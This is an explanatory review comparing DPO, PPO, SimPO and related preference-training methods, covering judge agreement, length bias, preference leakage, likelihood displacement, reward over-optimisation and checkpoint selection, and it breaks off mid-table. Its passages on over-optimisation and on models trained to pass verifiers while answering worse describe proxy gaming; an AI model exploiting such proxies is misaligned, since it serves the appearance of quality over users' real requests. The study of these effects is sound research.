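The third test used 170,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two replies. The researchers compared each method's replies with the ones people preferred. DPO was the only practical method that improved on the preferred replies, and it did about as well as generating 128 responses and using a reward model to pick one. The test included no real comparison with PPO, because the researchers couldn't get a public PPO model trained on the same data to beat untuned Pythia 2.8B. They treated the best of 128 responses as a rough substitute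 for PPO.

One example in the DPO paper shows that both the comparison replies and the judge, GPT-4, could be wrong. A user asked for 7 plus 2, and the dataset's preferred reply was "11". The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose "11" and called it accurate.

### Did people agree with GPT-4?

Twenty-five volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, compared pairs of Reddit summaries to check GPT-4's judgments. One summary in each pair came from PPO at a temperature of zero. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts, one asking which summary covered the important points better and one also asking for conciseness.

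| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 with the simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 asked for conciseness | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4 (simple) agrees with a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 (concise) agrees with a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | – | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which Rafailov and colleagues took as support for using it as a judge. But on DPO's summaries, the simple prompt produced higher agreement with people (70%) and a win rate further from the human one (47%) than the prompt that also mentioned conciseness. This can happen because agreement depends only on how many verdicts differ, while the error in a win rate also depends on which way they differ. The figures imply that GPT-4 ruled against DPO in about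 two thirds of its disagreements with people under the simple prompt, compared with 56% under the other.

The researchers had noticed that GPT-4 with the simple prompt chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. DPO did better when the prompt asked for conciseness, so PPO's summaries were probably wordier. A bias towards length therefore probably doesn't explain DPO's lead in this experiment.

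The lead is uncertain. The 58% comes from 272 judgements of about 150 pairs, so its margin of error is 6 to 8 points, depending on how independent the two judgements of each pair were. PPO also may not have been a strong baseline, because in 43% of comparisons with the SFT model it started from, people preferred the SFT model's summaries.

No model in these experiments had more than 6 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved mathematics, code or checkable constraints. The results show that a simple loss could train small models about as well as the PPO implementations the researchers had, but they leave open whether the same is true of larger models.

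### PPO with better settings

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much PPO depends on its settings. After SFT, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of a set of introductory programming problems. Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%, while PPO with a rescaled learning signal, much larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. Almost any other method would have looked better in a comparison that used only basic PPO.

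With these settings, PPO beat DPO on every task tested. On general conversation, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties, which gives PPO a 56% win rate if ties count as half. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, PPO solved 22.4% and the SFT model 15.2%. The DPO model solved none because it had started to write meaningless code. This collapse suggests that training went badly wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how DPO usually performs.

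Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO's weaknesses arise because its loss can be minimized while the model shifts probability to responses outside the preference data. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B 50% each and never generates C, and the data contains only the judgement that A is better than B. The DPO loss is at its minimum once B's probability is zero, even if A has 10% and C has 90%. PPO can't produce this outcome, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the model generates, including C.

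The problem should be smaller when the pairs resemble the model's own responses, and a test on safety data supports this. Ordinary DPO gave 55.4% safe responses. Extra SFT on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%, and four rounds of DPO on newly generated pairs raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5%, and an automatic scorer rated its responses much more helpful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also cites evidence that a mismatch between the preference data and the model's original domain hurts DPO more than PPO.

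The gap was much smaller in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They started from Tülu 2 13B and trained it with each method on the same five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. These are the average differences over 11 benchmarks:

| Category | PPO's lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction-following | +0.1 |
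| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Average of the six | +0.7 |

The instruction-following figure combines scores from IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval. PPO tended to do better than DPO on both versions of AlpacaEval, and led by 3.4 points on the second. If the figure is a simple average, PPO must have been roughly 3 points or more behind on IFEval. The combined figure would then obscure a disagreement between the measures, with an LLM judge preferring PPO's responses but DPO's meeting more of the constraints that IFEval's verifiers check.

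Data mattered far more than the choice of method. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites this work as showing that DPO can match PPO when the data is good. The results don't quite support that, since PPO scored 1.2 points higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the best of the datasets. But the same review puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times that of DPO, and many developers would accept a gap of about a point to avoid the extra cost.

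### Comparisons from 2026

Newer comparisons have no consistent winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores for eight kinds of prompt, from mathematics to role-play. PPO was ahead on SmolLM-3B (4.94 against 4.70), DPO was ahead on Llama-3.2-3B (6.45 against 6.23), and they were nearly tied on a third model (7.37 and 7.39). On the first two, the losing method left the model with a lower score than before training.

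In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) kept the data and training code fixed and changed only the algorithm. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the results measure accuracy rather than win rates. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, scored 58.0% and DPO scored 49.1%. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher, at 34.0% against 32.5%. On a harder mathematics test, five training methods scored within 0.54 points of one another.

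Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with plain DPO and 19 variants, five times each. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. The best one beat plain DPO by 4.1 points, which would have looked convincing in a paper that tested only that variant.

Even a comparison with the starting model can be inconclusive. In *AERO* (November 2026), a model trained with online DPO was not clearly distinguishable from its starting model on Arena-Hard, and two other trained models ranked below the starting model. The researchers kept length-controlled AlpacaEval as their main outside test.

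### Who still uses DPO?

DPO remains in use, often alongside reinforcement learning. In late 2025, Olmo 3's developers ran it before reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models from Swiss universities, released in October 2026, that instead went through SFT, then RLVR, then DPO. DPO used online pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and both offline and online pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model. It was the last stage for the larger model, while the smaller one was then trained on a published charter of values.

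Two recipes are too few to show how common DPO is. As the Apertus developers point out, even the strongest models with public weights usually come without their training recipes, and the leading companies disclose even less about theirs. The Apertus report describes the 8B model as better at following instructions than every other model in its comparison. DPO alone can't explain this result, since SFT and RLVR came first.

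### Longer responses and SimPO

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a model can easily learn a length preference from its training pairs. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training adds 0.02 to the log-probability of every token in both. The chosen response gains 6 and the rejected one 2, so the reward margin grows by 0.4, although the model has learned nothing about what makes one response better.

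*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies that found DPO particularly prone to length bias. The AlpacaEval experiments with concise and detailed responses showed that length alone can change a win rate a lot. But longer responses don't explain every gain. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) tested a related method whose responses were about as long as DPO's. The method won 25.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and length control raised this to 26.6%, so it evidently wasn't winning by giving longer responses than its opponent.

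SimPO, a variant from 2024, tries to fix the problem in training. It replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is the target for how far the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. In the example, both averages rise by 0.02, so the loss doesn't change. SimPO also drops the reference model, which saves memory but removes the explicit comparison with the starting model.

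*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO. More recent results are mixed:

| Model and test | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard (*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*) | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, eight kinds of prompt (*Mechanistic Analysis*) | 6.45 | 6.62 |
| SmolLM-3B, eight kinds of prompt (*Mechanistic Analysis*) | 4.70 | 4.59 |
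| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K (Li) | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K (Li) | 49.1% | 38.7% |

The result in the last row may reflect the settings more than SimPO itself. Li gives $\beta$ as 0.1 and $\gamma$ as 0.5. If that $\beta$ also applied to SimPO, the chosen response would reach its target only when its average log-probability was 5 higher than the rejected response's, making its tokens about 150 times as probable on average. Almost no pair could reach that, so a larger $\beta$ might have given a different result.

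SimPO's success on the 7-billion-parameter model also depended heavily on answer format. Its model scored 9.4 points higher than an SFT model when the scoring program required answers in an exact form. With a more lenient program, the SimPO model's score fell by 4.9 points and the SFT model's rose by 3.9, which cut the lead to about 0.6 points.

Another option is to add a length penalty to the DPO loss. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) combined such a penalty with protection against wrong labels and over-optimisation. The combination had a higher length-controlled win rate than online DPO with the length penalty alone.

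### When the judge also labelled the data

A judge may favour a model that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Mistral 7B, one on responses from GPT-4o and one on responses from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each of those two models then judged the copies against each other on AlpacaEval's prompts:

| Judge | Copy trained on GPT-4o wins | Copy trained on Gemini wins |
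|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The responses are the same in both rows, but each judge gave its own student the higher win rate. The researchers measure the percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both judges. The GPT-4o student's win rate was 55.1% under GPT-4o and 45.95% on average, a relative excess of 19.9%. The Gemini student's excess was 16.9%, and the mean of the two gives a leakage score of 18.4%. The score on Arena-Hard was 28.7%, which makes the average across the two benchmarks 23.6%.

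These figures are for SFT, where the student copies its teacher's text. For DPO, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written data, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two responses to each instruction. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. If the two students were otherwise equal, that score would mean that each won 52.6% of comparisons when judged by the model that labelled its data and 47.4% when judged by the other.

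This evidence is reassuring but limited. It comes from one pair of judges and one base model, and in the SFT experiments, rewording the judges' prompt alone changed some scores by 6 to 10 points. The DPO experiment also measures only the effect of labels. Many developers also use chosen responses written by a strong model, and if that model is related to the judge, the leakage could be closer to the SFT result.

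Judging with a different model from the teacher's family reduced the bias but didn't remove it. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the SFT score was 8.9%. The judges don't seem to recognise their students, since they did little better than guessing when asked to identify them. Style is a more likely cause, since the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style. Warning judges to be impartial didn't help, but adjusting their verdicts using human labels on similar comparisons more than halved the bias.

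Leakage could have affected some of the comparisons of preference data, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, the best of Ivison and colleagues' datasets, and GPT-4 models also judge AlpacaEval. Training on UltraFeedback gave an instruction-following score of 52.8, only 2 points higher than training on a smaller set of votes by Chatbot Arena users, so even a small bias might account for much of the difference. The 2023 summary and dialogue experiments don't have this problem, because people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 only judged the results.

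## Does a lower DPO loss mean better responses?

A lower DPO loss doesn't reliably mean better responses. The loss measures how far training has separated two fixed responses, and it can keep falling while the responses the model writes get worse. In one set of experiments on summaries, some models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Developers can therefore choose better between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, by comparing the responses each checkpoint writes.

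### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

| Quantity | What it measures | Responses it uses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | How far the chosen response's implicit reward is ahead of the rejected one's | Fixed pairs |
| Reward accuracy | How often the chosen response has the higher implicit reward | Fixed pairs |
| Ranking accuracy | How often the chosen response has the higher probability | Fixed pairs |
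| Win rate | How often a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's | New responses from the model |

The implicit reward depends on the change since the reference model, so reward accuracy shows which response gained more (or lost less) in training. It doesn't show which response the model now finds more probable. These three pairs all have a DPO loss of 0.474 when $\beta$ is 0.1:

| | Log-probability of the chosen response | Log-probability of the rejected response | Higher implicit reward | Higher probability |
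|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked pair from earlier | −42 → −40 | −50 → −53 | Chosen | Chosen |
| Both responses fall | −42 → −43 | −50 → −56 | Chosen | Chosen |
| Wrong order at the start | −50 → −48 | −42 → −45 | Chosen | Rejected |

In the second pair, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 and that of the rejected one falls by 6. The margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5, as in the first pair, but the model is now 63% less likely to write the response that people preferred. In the third pair, training has made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the model still gives the rejected one a higher probability.

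### How often do trained models rank pairs correctly?

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reported an early large test in 2024. The researchers took up to 1,000 pairs from each of several common preference datasets and found that most preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked fewer than 60% of them correctly. (One dataset, UltraFeedback, required the right order for four responses at once, which guessing achieves only 4% of the time.)

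To find out how much of this was avoidable, they calculated what perfect training would achieve. Let $q_{\text{ref}}$ be the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected response's under the reference model, and $q_{\text{ideal}}$ the same ratio after perfect training. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, and Bradley–Terry holds, then

$$q_{\text{ideal}} = q_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

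Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the chosen one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer the chosen response, perfect training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the rejected response's by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The new ratio is 58/148, or 0.39, so the chosen response is still less probable than the rejected one. If 70% prefer it, the ratio is about 32. The chosen response becomes the more probable one once about 62% of raters prefer it. With $\beta$ at 0.5, that threshold rises to about 92%.

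Perfect training would therefore still get some pairs wrong, but real models were much further off. These are results on AlpacaFarm, one of the datasets. The ideal depends on $\beta$, so the table gives the median over a range of values:

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Ranking accuracy, average per token | Ideal, average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
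| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The first column is below 50% probably because chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their total log-probability. Averaging per token removes most of that disadvantage, but the models still do little better than chance.

The ideal figures may be too high, because the formula treats a preference as nearly certain when a few raters happen to agree. The models also may not have trained on these pairs, so a second experiment uses pairs from a model's own training data.

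### Why DPO rarely reverses an order

The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of conversations. They tracked the validation loss, the loss on pairs kept out of training. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that its reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

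The reason is that the loss starts at 0.693 for every pair, however far behind the chosen response is. If the rejected response starts $c$ ahead in log-probability, the model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss is at or below $-\log \text{sigmoid}(\beta c)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1:

| Rejected response's initial lead | Loss at which the order changes | Weight of the pair at that point |
|---|---|---|
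| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight determines how strongly a pair affects the next training step. If the rejected response starts 50 ahead, the pair has almost no influence left by the time the chosen response catches up. Length alone can produce a large lead. A chosen response with 50 extra tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, would start about 35 behind.

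Ranking two responses in the wrong order may do little harm in practice. A log-probability of −42 is a probability of less than one in a billion billion, so the model will almost never write either response in the worked pair. The researchers studied ranking accuracy because it had motivated many preference-training methods, and they don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

The researchers also checked how ranking accuracy relates to win rate, using 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at various points in training and GPT-4 as the judge. At first the two rose together. As the model's weights moved further from those of the reference model, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so a check for ordinary overfitting would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers changed the loss to give the reference model more influence,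 ranking accuracy and win rate stayed more closely linked.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability while the training loss improves. The second pair in the table of equal losses is an example. Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability the two responses lose must go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

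They showed that both kinds can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each model read a statement and had to say whether it agreed. The figures are averages over ten runs with different prompts, at the point in training where the chosen answer had fallen furthest:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |
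| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" can make it say "Yes" because of how the model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has another list for each token. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. DPO pushes the hidden state towards the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

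Here is a made-up example with two numbers per token, the first for negative meaning and the second for plainness:

| Token | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86% |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, 1), which means less negative and plainer. Moving the hidden state by that amount widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" fits the new direction best. This happens because the subtraction removes the negative meaning that the two answers share, which was the most important part.

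For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score they call CHES. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets mean the same entry-by-entry product. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores they rose. Counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict this.

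The most worrying result came from a safety experiment in which researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to favour refusals. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs resembled a choice between "No" and "Never". Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss for the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

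For general instruction-following, Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign, because DPO has improved many models in spite of it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, go further and argue that some decline is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble what it would write itself. Their average change in log-probability is then roughly

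$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

which can't be positive. In the earlier example where training moved two responses from 50% each to 90% and 10%, this average is −0.51, although one of the responses became much more likely. A falling average therefore partly just shows that the model has changed. In their experiments, the win rate first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, then fell.

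### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Researchers had seen this rise and fall in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the first model's labels, then tracked the first model's score while they optimised against the second. Because the second model is an imperfect substitute for the first, optimising against it too hard can lower the first model's score.

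The same problem can occur with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, used seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the reference summaries. With all three methods, win rates rose as models moved away from the reference model, peaked, and then fell. When $\beta$ let models move far from the reference model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked within the first quarter of the training data.

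A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF also fits these win rates quite well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the set-up, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as this curve, so the exact shape is uncertain.

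Over-optimisation depended on both model size and method. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. This is better evidence for IPO than the bandit problems in its original paper. Over-optimisation persisted after correcting for length, so longer summaries can't fully explain it.

The DPO loss and reward accuracy had little relationship with the win rate for DPO or SLiC. For IPO, reward accuracy was weakly related to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

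### Have later remedies worked?

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. They show that the DPO loss also fits a different optimization problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If a response's probability changes by a factor $t$, its KL penalty contains the term $t \log t$, which is smallest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the optimal solution to that problem reduces the probability of each dataset response to at most about 37% of its original value.

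Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest when the probability hasn't changed. In effect, $\beta$ becomes $\beta/t$ for each response, so the penalty gets stronger as a response becomes less likely. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare it with the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
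| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO clearly prevented the decline. But its win rate stayed close to 50%, so it barely improved on the starting model. After one pass, the two methods were practically tied on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench too, so a developer could have stopped DPO there and done about as well. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, which may have held it back. They also found that, of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO.

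The SFT term that Razin and colleagues tested can keep the chosen responses from falling, but this doesn't protect everything else. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a length-normalised DPO loss and such a term. The chosen responses' rewards stayed almost flat, and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. Averaged over eight runs, accuracy on three tasks involving company filings changed very differently:

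| Task | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | −0.55 |
| Write a tool call in JSON | −3.52 |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | −30 |

The third task requires only a label, while most of the chosen responses in training were long explanations, so this mismatch may have caused the damage. Yuan doesn't claim to have shown this, because the study had only three tasks and no comparison run without the SFT term. The extraction result also depended on how answers were scored. Partway through training, exact matching gave 61.6% accuracy, but accepting "1" for "Item 1" raised it to 98.8%.

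*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in models that take images as well as text. Under standard DPO, the reward for chosen responses rose at first and then fell back to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses fell to −25. The paper's proposed remedy, which treats chosen and rejected responses differently, preserved more of the chosen responses' gain without reducing the margin between the two.

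Such changes to the loss don't necessarily raise accuracy. In Li's mathematics tests, 19 variants were not significantly more accurate than plain DPO. They included IPO, as well as DPOP and Cal-DPO, which address falling likelihoods. Mathematics accuracy may not reflect every benefit, but a healthier-looking training curve is not enough reason to recommend a method.

### Why win rate?

Zhang and Ranganath set two requirements for scoring a model that offer a general explanation for these failures. The first, preference-consistency, prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the response people like less. The second, prevalence-consistency, weights each prompt and response by how often it occurs.

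Only scores of this form meet both requirements:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{opponent}}\left[h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy don't qualify, because they give every pair in the dataset equal weight, including pairs of responses that the model would never write.

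One reason the DPO loss does not track win rate is that it is computed on a fixed set of response pairs. A model can rank every pair correctly and still become more likely to produce bad responses that aren't in the dataset.

The second reason would remain even if developers generated new pairs throughout training. The DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict people's choices, which is different from how often people choose the model's responses. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, 70% of people prefer the first, the reference model gives each 50%, and $\beta$ is 1:

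| Probability of the better response | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (before training) | 0.693 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.611 | 54% |
| 90% | 0.765 | 58% |

The loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%, which matches people's choices exactly. At 90%, the model wins more often, but its loss is higher than before training. Some of this is intentional, since $\beta$ is meant to keep the model near its reference. But Zhang and Ranganath also construct cases in which the loss improves without raising the win rate or bringing the model closer to the reference.

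### Reinforcement learning falls short of its advantage

RLHF shouldn't have this problem. If Bradley–Terry holds, its objective is a form of win rate minus the KL penalty, so improving the objective raises the win rate, lowers the penalty, or both. Zhang and Ranganath tested whether this advantage shows up in practice, using Pythia 2.8B and two datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's conversations. For each dataset they trained a judge model, the oracle, and used it both to relabel all the pairs and to measure the final win rates, so they knew the "true" preferences exactly.

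They ran RLHF once with a reward model learned from the labels and once with the oracle itself supplying the reward. These are win rates against the starting model:

| Dataset and source of the reward | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.01 | $\beta$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, learned reward model | 58.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| OpenAssistant, oracle | 46.2% | 53.7% | 44.3% | 49.6% |
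| Anthropic, learned reward model | 54.6% | 69.4% | 63.9% | 70.5% |
| Anthropic, oracle | 48.6% | 50.3% | 55.1% | 42.0% |

In theory, a smaller $\beta$ should raise the win rate, because it constrains the model less in maximizing the reward, and a perfect reward (an oracle) should raise it too. Neither did so consistently. With the oracle, five of the eight models did worse than the model they started from. Errors in the learned reward model therefore can't explain the shortfall, and Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the training algorithm, PPO, failed to get near the best solution. Across all their versions of this kind of training, however, a lower training loss went with a higher win rate.

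DPO came close to its expected win rate when $\beta$ kept it near the reference model, but fell short with weaker regularisation. SFT on the preferred responses performed about as expected, but its expected gain is small. In the two-response example, it would raise the probability of the better response to 60% and the win rate to 52%. The methods with the best objectives were the hardest to train, which is a good reason to combine methods, as many developers do.

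### What the argument leaves open

The proof allows any increasing $h$, so it doesn't single out one score. Suppose one model wins 60% of the time on every prompt, and another wins 95% of the time on half the prompts and 30% on the rest. The second has the higher ordinary win rate, 62.5%. But if $h$ is the logarithm, which penalises low probabilities more heavily, the first model scores higher. An evaluator who cares about avoiding very bad results could reasonably choose the logarithm.

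More importantly, the proof covers only preference data, and evaluators often have other evidence. If two tiramisu recipes both break a constraint against repeating words, a judge can still prefer one, and the win rate won't show that both failed, but a verifier will. The proof doesn't make the verifier's result less valid, because the verifier uses information that the preferences don't contain.

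### Choosing a checkpoint

The loss is still useful for detecting bugs and runs that fail to learn, but it can look normal when a model has got worse. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first DPO run that converged but left the model scoring below its SFT checkpoint on benchmarks. The same recipe had worked on an ordinary model, but Instella-MoE's layers divide the work among specialised subnetworks. The team solved the problem by turning off the mechanisms that balance work among the subnetworks, which it had set up for much higher learning rates.

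Choosing a model by its margin can be just as misleading. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained Llama 2 7B with 13 values of $\beta$ and found a correlation of −0.91 between the final margin and performance on logic questions. A developer who picked the Llama model with the largest margin would have chosen one of the weaker models on these questions. However, the test had only three logic questions, and the correlation for Mistral 7B was +0.27. Margins from runs with different $\beta$ are also hard to compare, because $\beta$ is a multiplier in the margin.

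Stopping when the validation loss is lowest doesn't solve the problem either. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss didn't have the highest win rate. The paper argues that developers can't monitor win rates during training and proposes training an ensemble of models instead.

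That objection seems too strong. Developers can save checkpoints and compare their responses afterwards, and Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate or another measure besides the loss. Comparing ten checkpoints with the SFT model on 500 prompts, in both orders, takes 10,000 judgements. At Arena-Hard's 2024 prices, that would cost about $200. Developers can also read some responses, as *Olmo 3*'s developers did when they tried candidate checkpoints on informal "vibe-test" questions.

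If the model has to meet constraints, the developer should run verifiers on the same responses. A model can have a higher win rate even though it has become worse at following constraints, as the results for Olmo 3's strong–weak pairs showed.

The final win rate should come from new prompts, which are needed to tell how much of the best checkpoint's lead was luck. With 500 prompts and a true win rate of 50%, the measured win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of their measured win rates would average about 53.4%. The inflation is probably smaller in practice, because checkpoints from one run answer the same prompts in similar ways.

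## What happens when constraint checks are used for training?

Training a language model with verifiers makes it much better at meeting constraints, including types not in the training data. But a verifier doesn't check whether a response answers the request, and models trained only to pass verifiers tend to give worse answers. Two remedies kept answers close to their original quality, but each lost more than half of the improvement on constraints.

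### Tülu 3 8B after each stage

DPO raised Tülu 3 8B's scores on both constraints and general helpfulness. Pyatkin and colleagues then took the DPO version and trained it further with RLVR on constraints alone, which moved the two in opposite directions:

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
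| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
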